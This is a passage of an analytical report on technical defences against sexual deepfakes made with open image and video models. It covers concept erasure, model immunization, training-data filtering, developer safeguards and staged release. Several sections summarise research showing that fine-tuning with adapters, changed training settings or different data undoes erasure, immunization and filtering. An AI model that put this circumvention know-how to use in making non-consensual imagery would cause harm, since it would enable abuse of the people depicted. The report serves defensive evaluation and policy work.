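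Erasure could still make the adapter worse, or force its maker to use more photographs. AdvUnlearn's partial success with Van Gogh suggests that some edits slow down later training. Developers who want that effect would do better to use safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. Researchers could easily measure the effect of erasure by training adapters of the same volunteers on an original and an erased model, using the same photographs, and comparing the identity scores. They would need volunteers whom the original model can already draw, or there would be nothing to erase.

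Low recognition rates on name prompts, such as the 4.3% for *MACE* or the zeros on Flux, therefore aren't evidence that an erasure protects against adapters. An erasure can score perfectly on these prompts and still not hinder someone who trains an adapter on 20 photographs with a gaming computer.

### Where erasure can still help

Erasure is most useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users can't alter the weights. Shivam and colleagues intend their method for this setting and say that it is "not a tamper-resistant removal mechanism" for people who control the software. Erasing another person takes about 925 kilobytes of stored data and no retraining, so a company could act on a request quickly. The company would still have to restrict uploaded photographs and adapters, which can supply the face of someone the user hasn't named in the prompt.

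A removable add-on isn't much use for downloadable models. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) build the erasure into a layer that every prompt has to pass through, so that users can't simply detach it (*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*). They tested this on artistic styles and objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Infinity, so its effect on faces is unknown.

Even a reversible erasure could deter some casual users. Someone who types an actress's name into the model will get a picture of a stranger and may not bother to look for an adapter. However, this group may be small. Users downloaded likeness models from Civitai almost 15 million times, even though the popular base models at the time could already draw many celebrities. Many people evidently wanted a better likeness and were willing to download a file to get it. They could also keep using models they downloaded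 before the erasure.

A person may also want to be removed even if no one is abusing her likeness. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances, and researchers often cite it as a reason for this work. Erasing someone from a trained model lets a developer respond without retraining the whole model, but a test with name prompts shows only that the name no longer produces the face. Liu and Zhang argue that current methods suppress a concept without fully removing it, so a developer who promised complete deletion would be overstating the result.

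Concept resurgence also makes it unclear who is responsible when an erased face returns. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether a developer must make an erasure permanent, or whether responsibility passes to someone who later fine-tunes the model and restores the face by accident. A developer could at least repeat the recognition test after each of its own updates, and after some typical fine-tuning, before telling people it has removed them.

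### The burden of an opt-out list

A developer would need a list of the people who want to be removed. For a celebrity, erasing the name may be enough. For most private people, erasing the name would accomplish nothing, because the model doesn't connect the name to their face, and doing so could affect prompts about others who share it.

A list that protected private people would have to include their names and pictures of their faces. *IREU* needs a picture of each person it removes, and a host would need one to recognize and block uploaded photographs of that person. Many of the people listed would already fear this kind of abuse, and a leak would give abusers their names and pictures. Every developer would need access to the list, including small teams with little money for security.

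Storing face-recognition embeddings (numbers computed from a face) instead of photographs would reduce the risk only somewhat. Arc2Face generates realistic pictures of a person from such embeddings, so anyone who stole the list could use it to generate pictures of the people on it.

As with proof of consent, the operator would have to check identity documents, or someone could have a rival or a public figure removed without that person's knowledge. Some genuine requests would also be hard to decide, such as one from a head of government who wanted to stop satirical pictures. Grebe and colleagues warn that erasure could suppress lawful expression or political content, and they recommend that developers disclose what they have erased. But publishing private people's names would defeat much of the purpose of removing them from the model.

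The list of people to remove could also easily grow longer than the methods can handle. Wagner and Cetinic identified 16,078 people depicted by adapters on Civitai alone, about 160 times as many as *MACE* erased.

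## Can released weights be made to resist training on a face?

Nobody has yet shown that released weights can be made to resist training on a face. Researchers have altered image models so that later training on a chosen subject works poorly, but much of the protection disappears when someone trains the model in a way the developer didn't anticipate. The main tests used objects, art styles and sexual content, not faces. To protect particular people, a developer also has to know who they are before releasing the model.

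Immunization is meant to stop a released model from learning a person's face from photographs. Concept erasure leaves the model able to do this and only stops it from drawing the person when prompted with her name. Ideally, training an immunized model on a forbidden subject would fail, while training it on anything else would work as before.

### How IMMA works

IMMA, the method with which Zheng and Yeh introduced this idea for text-to-image models, solves one optimisation problem inside another:

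$$\max_{\theta \in \mathcal{S}} L_A(x'_I,\, c';\, \theta,\, \phi^{*}) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi} L_A(x'_A,\, c';\, \theta,\, \phi)$$

Here *c′* is the forbidden subject. *θ* stands for the base model's weights and *φ* for the numbers that fine-tuning changes, such as the two small matrices in a LoRA. *L_A* is the training loss of a fine-tuning method *A*, and *x′_A* and *x′_I* are two separate samples of pictures of the subject. The set *S* limits which base weights the developer changes, and Zheng and Yeh chose those in the cross-attention layers.

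The right-hand part simulates someone training an adapter by finding the *φ* that best reproduces the subject. The left-hand part changes the base weights to make the error after this training as large as possible. *Anti-DreamBooth* has a similar structure, but its defender changes the photographs instead of the model.

To immunise a model against one woman's face, a program would train an adapter for one step on some of her photographs, measure the partly trained adapter's error on others, adjust the base weights to increase that error, and repeat. When Zheng and Yeh skipped the adapter training and only increased the error, the model produced poor pictures even after they trained it on a different, permitted subject.

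A model with a single number shows why this can work and why it may not last. Suppose the model's output is *θ + φ*, the correct output is *c*, and each training step closes a fifth of the gap between them. If *φ* starts at zero, the gap after *n* steps is

$$0.8^{\,n}\,\lvert c-\theta\rvert$$

If the developer moves *θ* so that the starting gap is 10 instead of 1, the error is still large after a few steps of training. But after about ten extra steps the gap is back to 1, and training continues as if the developer had done nothing. Real models are far more complicated, but there too the developer sets only the starting point, and the trainer decides how to proceed. To cause more than a short delay, the developer must also make each later step less effective.

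### What happened in IMMA's tests

Zheng and Yeh first tested whether IMMA could stop a model from relearning objects that had been erased from it. They erased ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and petrol pumps, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and then trained a LoRA on pictures of each. The share of generated pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased object rose from 1.3% to 45.5% without IMMA, but reached only 2.2% with it.

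The tests closest to likeness adapters used ten sets of four to six photographs, each showing one particular object or place, such as a chair or a lighthouse. Zheng and Yeh measured protection with the similarity gap ratio:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{M(x_r,\, x_A) - M(x_r,\, x_I)}{M(x_r,\, x_A)}$$

In this formula, *x_r* is a real photograph of the subject, *x_A* is a picture generated by an ordinary model after fine-tuning, and *x_I* is one generated by an immunized model after fine-tuning. *M* measures the similarity of two pictures. If immunization cuts the similarity to the real photograph from 0.60 to 0.45, the ratio is 25%. The table gives averages for two versions of *M*, based on the image-recognition models CLIP and DINO.

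| Fine-tuning method | SGR with CLIP | SGR with DINO | Subjects learned better with IMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 9% | 37% | 0 of 10 |
| DreamBooth | 2% | 12% | 2 of 10 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 7% | 28% | 0 of 10 |

The protection was weakest against DreamBooth, which can change more of the model than the other two. All 30 people in a user study thought the pictures made without IMMA looked more like the subject, so the difference was visible. But it's hard to predict without testing whether a friend would still recognise the face. People notice small differences in faces, so a modest loss of similarity might spoil the likeness, or it might just make the picture slightly worse and leave the person easy to identify.

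IMMA also damaged things it was supposed to leave alone. In the test with erased objects, the classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. For the personal subjects, Zheng and Yeh report that immunization changed pictures of permitted subjects less than pictures of the forbidden one, but the permitted ones could still have become noticeably worse.

### Later methods for image models

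Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, tried to reduce this damage. Their method alternates between training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on permitted pictures and making it worse at the forbidden subject. For the second part, it minimises

$$L_{\text{immunize}} = L_{\text{max}} + \beta\, L_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term falls as the model's error on the forbidden pictures rises. The second, weighted by *β*, pushes the model's internal signals for those pictures towards random noise, so that later training has less to rebuild. *GIFT* doesn't imitate any particular fine-tuning method, and its protection held against both DreamBooth and LoRA.

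In tests on 26 objects, Abdalla and colleagues found that *GIFT* preserved permitted subjects much better than IMMA, though it was slightly worse at resisting forbidden ones. With longer training, the model began to relearn Van Gogh's style, but it produced near-copies of the training pictures and couldn't paint a cat in that style. A similar failure with faces would be useful, because a model that can only reproduce a woman's holiday photographs can't put her in a new scene. But *GIFT* handles only one forbidden subject at a time and needs a representative set of pictures of it.

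Another approach is to slow training down. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) does this by changing the condition number *κ*, the ratio between the steepest and gentlest curvature of the loss. For simple, bowl-shaped losses, each step of standard training multiplies the squared distance to the best solution by at most 1 − 1/*κ*. Reducing the squared distance to 1% of its starting value therefore takes at most 44 steps if *κ* is 10, and at most about 4,600 if *κ* is 1,000.

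But Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that this is only an upper bound, so training can go much faster than it suggests. They argue that the loss also has to be nearly flat around the released weights, so that the first steps achieve little. Their experiments are on language models.

Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues say that earlier defences fail because real users train for thousands of steps (*Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, 2026). Their method, CLAMP, tries to make each step of harmful training smaller than the last. If the first step has length 1 and every later step is at most 0.9 times as long as the one before, their total length cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the training lasts. CLAMP would therefore avoid the weakness of the single-number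 model above if the steps do shrink in this way.

### Training that the developer didn't expect

In the most thorough check of these claims, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested IMMA, CLAMP and MIMA (a version of IMMA for several subjects) on artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first trained the models as each method's developers had assumed, then changed the training in several ways. The table shows the effect of changing one ordinary setting. The similarity gap ratio is averaged over three similarity measures and all the artists or groups tested.

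| Method | Training as expected | Training with one setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0% | 3.5% |
| CLAMP | 29.5% | 9.2% |
| MIMA | 20.8% | −5.3% |

The negative figure means that models immunised with MIMA learned the styles better than non-immunised models. Li and colleagues also tried immunising models with the same setting that the later training would use, but this helped little. IMMA and CLAMP still protected all five styles less well than in the original test. A condition-number method, which they tested on image classifiers, also lost much of its effect.

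IMMA's average fell from 20.0% to 13.3% with a different set of pictures, even though they were in the same style. This matters for faces because an abuser will rarely have exactly the photographs the developer used.

Switching to another type of adapter may weaken the protection less. Zheng and Yeh show examples in which immunization against DreamBooth also worked against textual inversion, and vice versa.

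Chris Thomas, one of the researchers behind the 2026 tests, had also worked on CLAMP, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain the unfavourable results. The tests didn't include *GIFT* or *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025). The latter tries to avoid this weakness by simulating a range of datasets, fine-tuning methods and settings. Such methods might do better, but after these results it is up to their developers to show that they do.

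### What happened with language models

Much of this work borrows from research on language models, where developers want to stop people from fine-tuning away a model's refusal to help with, say, weapons. *GIFT* took its noise term from that research. Language-model researchers usually call defenses against such fine-tuning tamper-resistant safeguards.

These safeguards have also performed worse under stricter tests than early claims suggested. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that they make models somewhat safer but leave harmful knowledge that people can still access without fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) warns that tests on the unmodified model can make safeguards look better than they are, and subjects models to many kinds of tampering instead. Nguyen and colleagues say that a realistic test should let the attacker choose the training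 settings within a given budget.

Image developers can copy the stricter testing, but thorough removal would help less. A language model may already contain the dangerous knowledge, whereas a base image model usually contains nothing about a private person's face. The developer has to prevent the model from learning that face from 20 photographs, and this kind of learning is what makes an open-weight model useful.

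### The victims nobody can list

IMMA needs pictures of the forbidden subject, so a developer can use it only for people on a list. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) introduced MIMA, which protects two or three subjects at once, but adapters on Civitai depicted thousands of people. Even a method that could handle that many would miss private people nobody thought to list and anyone who became famous after the release.

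Restricting content during the original training doesn't solve this. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a model so that restricted content ends up mostly in a separate part, which the developer can remove. They give celebrities as an example of such content. But the method covers only concepts that the developer knows about before training, so it doesn't cover private people such as somebody's neighbour.

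A developer could instead try to make the weights resist training on any face. That would need no list and would cover future victims, but it would also block professional headshots, family portraits and adapters that performers make of themselves. No change to the weights can separate these uses from abuse, because a woman who makes an adapter of herself and an ex-boyfriend who makes one of her may use the same photographs and software. The two training runs are then identical, so blocking one also blocks the other.

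The developer could still offer likeness training on its own servers to people who prove consent. That would preserve many lawful uses, though customers would have to give the developer their photographs and identity documents. It would also do nothing about image-editing models, which don't need likeness training.

A narrower aim is to let the model learn faces but prevent it from combining a real person's face with nudity. This would target the main abuse while allowing headshots and most satire. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method can remove combinations of concepts, so the idea is plausible. But the model cannot distinguish real people's faces from invented ones, so the restriction would have to cover both. It would also have to survive further training on faces, on nudity and on both together, since users can combine separate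 adapters. None of the immunization tests described above measured this.

*LoRAShield* (2025) applies a similar restriction to the adapter. A hub edits someone's portrait adapter before sharing it, so that it still produces ordinary portraits but fails when a user asks for harmful content. This could help a hub enforce the limits of someone's consent, but it doesn't affect an adapter that an abuser trains and never uploads.

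### Blocking sexual content altogether

Removing a model's ability to make any sexual image is simpler than blocking only the combination of sexual content and a real person's likeness, and researchers have tested it. It would protect people from sexual fakes without anyone having to list whom to protect, but it would also block lawful erotic art and consensual adult work.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, retrain the decoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that turns the compressed image into pixels, so that it outputs almost nothing when the image is sexual. They then harden the decoder and the denoising network against harmful training by simulating it, much as IMMA does. Human reviewers found that 3% of the prompts in one standard set produced unsafe pictures, compared with 40% for the original model.

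One earlier defence without this hardening failed after about two steps of fine-tuning, and another after about ten. *Patronus* held as long as the trainer used fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 steps, then began to fail occasionally. Its developers say this means an attacker needs ten times as much data and 25 times as much computing. They also say that no defence can stop someone with unlimited resources, who could train a new model.

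IMMA's benefit was smaller. After LoRA training on nude pictures, a model that had nudity erased produced 60% less detectable nudity than the original model. With IMMA added, it produced 80% less.

Even after a 25-fold increase, 500 steps is a short training run. A skilled person also has to restore a model's ability to make sexual images only once, and can then share the result for others to combine with likeness adapters. Resistance to a particular person's face is better in this respect, because an abuser would have to overcome it separately for each victim. However, it requires a list of people to protect, while suppressing sexual images does not.

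### Older models remain available

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL came out before IMMA, and people already have copies on their own computers. A user who finds that a new model resists training can go back to one of these. What counts is therefore the cheaper of the two options:

$$\text{cost to the abuser} = \min(C_{\text{new}},\, C_{\text{old}})$$

Once it takes more effort to get an acceptable fake from the protected model than from an older one, making the protected model more resistant does nothing further to hinder someone who is satisfied with the older model's pictures.

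Suppose that 40% of the people making likeness adapters use protected models, that the protection stops half of them, and that two-thirds of those stopped go back to SDXL. The number of people making adapters then falls by only 0.4 × 0.5 × 1/3, or about 7%. If 90% use protected models, the protection still stops half of them, and only a quarter of those stopped go back, the number falls by about 34%.

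The limit should therefore weaken as older models start to look dated, but this could take years. On Civitai, likeness makers adopted Flux within months of its release, but SDXL, released in 2023, was still widely used for celebrity fakes on 4chan in early 2026. People may also be slower to leave older models if protection makes new ones worse at ordinary subjects, as IMMA did. If even one good new model comes out without protection, abusers can use that instead.

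### How much extra cost would be enough?

Slower training would hinder people who make many adapters much more than people who make one. If a defence for faces achieved the 25-fold increase that *Patronus* claims for sexual content, training an adapter would take about six hours instead of 15 minutes. Someone obsessed with an ex-girlfriend could still train one overnight. But the Civitai account that had uploaded 975 likeness models would have needed about 254 days of computing instead of ten.

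A defence like this could therefore reduce the mass production of celebrity adapters while barely protecting anyone from a determined acquaintance. It would still be useful, since most people who used Civitai's likeness models downloaded them ready-made. But it would have to last, because one improved training program could make training on a face easy again for everyone.

A fair test would give outside teams a realistic amount of computing power and time, such as a gaming computer for 24 hours, and let them choose their own training settings. The teams would train adapters on images of consenting volunteers, using the protected model, the same model before protection, and SDXL. People who know the volunteers would judge the likenesses. If the protected model's likenesses were no better than SDXL's for the same effort, abusers would gain nothing by switching to it. The teams should also train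 the protected model on permitted subjects, to check that protection hasn't made it worse at learning in general.

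## Do developers' choices at release change how models are misused?

Developers' choices at release probably affect which models people misuse, but nobody has shown that these choices reduce the total amount of abuse. The clearest case is Stable Diffusion 2.0. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the model's training data, and people who wanted to make sexual pictures mostly used other versions.

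Making a sexual fake of someone requires a model that can both reproduce their likeness and draw sexual content. Developers can't identify every future victim, but they can weaken a model's ability to draw sexual content without knowing who the victims would be. They can leave sexual images out of the training data or fine-tune the finished model to suppress sexual content. They can also withhold the weights until they have seen how people use the model.

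### Ten open video models

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that developers of open video models are repeating the mistakes of image developers in 2022. They chose ten model families that each had more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. They then searched for each name on six Reddit forums about AI images and videos, three of them sexual. They also searched for models on Civitai and an archive of its files, and for videos on Civitai. For each model they calculated

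$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{model's share of the sexual results}}{\text{model's share of the other results}}$$

Wan, for example, accounted for 40.08% of results on the sexual forums and 15.79% on the others, a ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means that a model has a larger share of results on the sexual forums than on the others. The table lists these ratios alongside what the developers said publicly or told the researchers by email.

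| Model | Ratio, Reddit | Ratio, models on Civitai and archive | Filtering of sexual training data | Tests for sexual content | Licence mentions NCII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | One sentence | None reported | No |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 0.46 | – | None reported | None reported | Yes |
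| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 0.30 | 0.71 | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | Yes, by email | Yes, by email | No |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | None reported | None reported | No |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | None reported | None reported | No |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| SeedVR2 | 0.00 | 0.82 | None reported | None reported | No |

None of the ten developers reported fine-tuning its model to suppress sexual content, releasing it in stages, or testing what it could do after others fine-tuned it. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten, and only the makers of CogVideoX replied.

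The researchers conclude that people use Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video disproportionately for sexual content. The evidence is consistent only for Wan, whose ratio was above 1 in all three searches. LTX-Video's ratio was above 1 only for models, and HunyuanVideo's ratio was above 1 only for videos on Civitai.

### Do the safeguards explain the differences?

Because the ratio compares two shares, it accounts for a model's general popularity. It also partly accounts for release date, since older models have had longer to accumulate both kinds of results. However, it doesn't account for quality, and someone making fakes of a real woman may care more about realistic bodies than someone animating a landscape. It also doesn't account for the models' different purposes. SeedVR2 restores existing videos and Stable Virtual Camera shows a scene from new viewpoints, so few people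 would choose either to make pornography, whatever its developer had done about safety.

Licence terms show no sign of reducing misuse. The five models whose licences prohibit NCII had a median ratio of 0.46 on Reddit, compared with 0.05 for the five whose licences don't mention it. Ten models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the gap is the opposite of what we would expect if prohibitions deterred misuse.

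The effect of data filtering is also unclear. Only the developers of Wan and CogVideoX reported filtering their data, and the models' ratios on Reddit were 2.54 and 0.08, respectively. Mochi 1 had one of the lowest ratios, though its developers reported no safeguards. Some developers may have filtered their data without reporting it, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that such sparse reporting kept them from linking safeguards directly to harm.

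The study also measures sexual content in general, because searching for NCII would have raised legal and ethical problems. The researchers assume that the two go together, which seems reasonable for photorealistic video models. They don't count how many derived models people use for abuse. In May 2026 they searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with NCII and found more than 29,000 models. Some of the terms are everyday words, though, and the researchers say that a match doesn't prove a model's purpose.

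### Was the misuse predictable?

The argument that this misuse was foreseeable relies more on history than on these ratios. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022, after training it on web data that included a lot of pornography. It had run a beta test, written a licence and added a filter for sexual images, but people running the model privately could ignore the licence and switch off the filter. Fine-tuning tools then made it easy to depict anyone, and sexual fakes surged within months.

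OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, a comparable image generator, four months earlier. OpenAI filtered sexual images from the training data, kept the weights private, and checked prompts and outputs. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 for NCII on a large scale.

A company releasing an open video model in 2025 could therefore have expected people to use it for sexual fakes. It is less certain that better data filtering would have prevented this. DALL-E 2 differed from Stable Diffusion in so many ways that we can't use its record to separate the effect of filtering from the effect of keeping the weights private.

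### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI's next release is a better comparison because the company kept the weights open but changed the training data. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it used an automatic filter to remove adult images. A model trained on both sexual content and pictures of children can combine them, and according to The Decoder, a technology news site, Stability AI's then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said that no critic could explain why a company should publish such a model.

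Many users were furious. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* attributes the anger partly to the loss of most sexual content. One Reddit user, quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, later wrote that people had abandoned the model "because it can not generate any NSFW content." Creative Bloq, a design magazine, quoted a user who told others not to worry, because they would soon be generating naked celebrities again. Mostaque pointed out that anyone could fine-tune the model on sexual images.

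Very few people seem to have bothered. Kamachee and colleagues counted the results on Civitai for three generations of the model:

| Generation | Sexual models | Sexual models per non-sexual model | Results of three searches for sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | At least 179,345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | At least 300,000 |

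Version 2.x had about 199 times fewer sexual models than version 1.x, but it was also unpopular for everything else. The ratios imply roughly 75,700 non-sexual models for 1.x and only 930 for 2.x, about 81 times fewer. The difference therefore breaks down as

$$199 \;\approx\; \underbrace{81}_{\text{fewer models of every kind}} \times \underbrace{2.45}_{\text{smaller sexual share}}$$

The filter may also explain part of the factor of 81, since some users who left over sexual content would also have made other models. But Stability AI made other changes in version 2.0, including a new text encoder, and users complained that this version was poor at celebrities and artists' styles. Low quality in general is a less likely explanation, because Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that the pictures were noticeably better.

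The low counts also don't show that filtering can stop people determined to undo it. Users had little reason to retrain version 2.0 while they could download version 1.x for free, which could already draw sexual images. Researchers at Stanford University called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That model remained easily accessible until the company Runway ML took it down in August 2024, so people had two years to save copies.

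Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023. The model's technical report doesn't say whether the training data included sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from the model's uses that the company had started including them again. SDXL has the highest share of sexual models of the three, and it was the most common base model for celebrity fakes in the 2026 study of 4chan. Stability AI's filtering therefore made one model unattractive for sexual content for about eight months, and people could use another model during that time.

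### Wan, a filtered model that people misuse anyway

Alibaba's report on Wan 2.1 says that the company scored all its training data for sexual content and used the scores to filter it. The report doesn't give the threshold, the amount removed or the scoring's error rate, and Alibaba did not answer the researchers' questions. Yet Wan accounts for 62% of the results for sexual video models on Civitai and its archive, and people used it to make about two-thirds of the videos in the 4chan study.

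Alibaba's filter may have let through a lot of sexual material, in which case a stricter one could have prevented some of the misuse. Or the filter may have worked, and users may have added the missing ability with adapters, of which Civitai hosts thousands for video models. Stricter filtering would then have gained little. Someone could find out which happened by measuring how often the unmodified model produces sexual content on a standard set of test prompts, but Alibaba has not published such a test.

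When Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out, users switched to a similar model without the filter. By contrast, people who wanted sexual videos in 2025 may have found Wan so much better than its rivals that adapting it was worth the effort.

### How long does filtering hold up against fine-tuning?

The most careful experiment on filtering and fine-tuning concerns child sexual abuse material rather than real people's likenesses. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests removing all images of children from the training data, so that a model can't combine children with the adult sexual content it has learned. The experiment used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the illegal material.

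They compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94%, which would leave millions of children in a dataset of billions of images. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. To measure difficulty, they used the number of attempts someone needs for a 95% chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, this is the smallest *n* for which

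$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

With the filtered models, *n* was at most 12, so at least a fifth of the attempts succeeded, though the children in the pictures looked six to eight years older. After brief fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

The test closest to likeness adapters used DreamBooth to fine-tune models on photographs of three child actors whom the models had never learned. Filtering did not significantly change whether judges recognised the child. The test involved only three actors and five judges from the research team, so it could have missed a modest effect.

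Creţu and colleagues also asked whether a perfect filter would do better. To simulate one, they used a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was released. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after fine-tuning with a LoRA, the model could draw it, including with glasses on.

They conclude that current filters for children give "no protection to open-weight models." Kamachee and colleagues cite this study but say that filtering sexual images substantially raises the barriers to misuse. The two positions are easier to reconcile in terms of time. Creţu and colleagues call a model secure against a given attacker if

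$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \;\ge\; t_{\max}$$

where *t*₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, *t*₂ is the time per attempt, *Q* is the number of attempts, and *t*<sub>max</sub> is the longest that the attacker would persist. A company running a model on its own servers can keep *t*₁ out of play by not allowing adaptation, so filtering protects people to the extent that it raises *Q*. Anyone with the weights can spend a little time on *t*₁ and bring *Q* back down. Filtering then delays a skilled person by less than an hour, but it may well stop a teenager who has never fine-tuned anything, at least until someone shares an adapter that restores what the filter removed.

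### What developers document in 2026

Black Forest Labs has published the most detailed account of safeguards for open image models, *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). The company filters nude and pornographic images from its training data and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child abuse material. After training, it fine-tunes each model to suppress non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It also sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, but it doesn't say how many it has sent or how many succeeded.

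The company also paid for outside testing, which none of the ten video developers had reported for NCII. Cinder, a trust-and-safety firm, gave about 3,800 prompts to the five FLUX.2 models and to popular open models from other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Some prompts were direct and others disguised the request. Many included a photograph of a person to undress. Human reviewers judged whether the person in each result was undressed and still identifiable. The FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as the others. Fine-tuning before release had cut their failures by 77% to 98% from earlier versions.

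These differences are large, and the before-and-after result is good evidence that the fine-tuning worked on the released weights, because the same reviewers judged versions of the same models. But Black Forest Labs chose the rivals, and it reports failures relative to the worst model instead of as a percentage of prompts. The percentage matters because it determines how many attempts someone would need. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 2%, for example, the formula above gives 149 attempts instead of 14 for a 95% chance of success. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives a time of about four seconds a picture for the company's newest open model on a top gaming card, so the extra attempts would take about nine minutes of computing.

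The tests also left out adapters. Black Forest Labs says that Cinder's evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", including LoRAs, though it expects its safeguards to make modification harder. They may, but erasure and immunization methods have often seemed effective until someone fine-tuned the model. To test this, Cinder could fine-tune a FLUX.2 model and a rival on the same material, with the same computing budget, and run its 3,800 prompts again. Without such a test, the tenfold advantage has been shown only for the models as released.

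This gap has become more important since Black Forest Labs released the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein in October 2026. The release included a base version "built for fine-tuning", and common training tools supported LoRAs for it from the first day. A compressed version runs on a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the model can edit pictures using up to ten reference images. Cinder's published results cover FLUX.2, so they don't establish how this model behaves.

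Outsiders can't check how the training data for any of these models was filtered. Black Forest Labs says in its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) that it takes steps to filter "harmful and illegal content", but the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no published list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev].

Licences have become stricter, mainly for businesses. In September 2026, Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1, an open model for generating and editing pictures, under a licence that allows research use but requires a separate licence for commercial use, according to the news site gen-ai.news (2026). The previous version had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*. The *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* also limits free use to non-commercial purposes. Such terms won't deter private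 users, but they could help against commercial nudifier sites, because a developer can sue a business for using its model without permission and doesn't have to prove that any particular picture was abusive.

### Should developers hold the weights back?

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model on its own servers or to selected testers, watches how people use it, and fixes problems before publishing the weights. Black Forest Labs followed a similar order in 2026, though not necessarily for the same reasons. It opened early access to *FLUX 3* in July and published the weights of the smaller Klein model 12 weeks later. In December it announced FLUX 3.1 Image, which it offers through its servers and by licensing the weights to companies (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026).

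In a staged release, developers can observe only the kinds of misuse that testers are able to attempt. Stability AI ran a beta test in 2022, but testers typing prompts into a website couldn't show what others would do with adapters. A stage in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers would be more informative, because the developer could see what they train it to make. This stage would be pointless, though, unless the developer was prepared to delay or cancel the open release if the results were bad.

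The case for withholding weights is that publication is permanent and the people who bear the risk have no say in it. A company can fix a hosted model, but nobody can fix the copies of Wan on people's computers. Keeping weights private does not guarantee safety, since Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour in January 2026, but xAI could still change what Grok would do. Many of the legitimate benefits also seem available without publishing the weights, since a studio or a shop can license the weights under a contract.

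Defenders of openness reply that a contract suits established companies, not students, hobbyists or small start-ups. Black Forest Labs argues that open models support competition and let people build tools that the models' developers never imagined. People who run a model at home also don't have to send private photographs to a company. Performers who make consensual adult material may have no alternative to open models, because many hosted services refuse it. Research on preventing abuse has also depended on openness. Researchers used open models such as Stable Diffusion to develop and test almost every method of protecting photographs, erasing people from models and resisting fine-tuning, and independent teams needed the weights to show where those methods failed.

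Kamachee and colleagues accept much of this. They don't want to prohibit powerful open models, and they warn that staged release may burden academics and small developers more than large companies. They mainly argue against the view that safeguards are useless because unsafe models are already available. They cite research on digital piracy, in which removing links to pirated copies from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find the copies. This supports the idea that inconvenience changes behaviour, but suggests the effect is modest. The two cases also differ, because someone who can't easily pirate a film can buy it, while someone who finds one image model inconvenient can download another for free.

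The effect of delaying a release therefore depends on what else people can download. If a new model is only about as good as existing open ones, withholding it denies honest users a tool and barely hinders abusers. If it is much better, as Flux was for still images in 2024, abusers have no equivalent to fall back on, and holding it back for a few months of testing could prevent some abuse during that time. Developers of much better models therefore have the strongest reason to wait, but they also have the most to gain from releasing first.

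## What do laws on images and on tools add?

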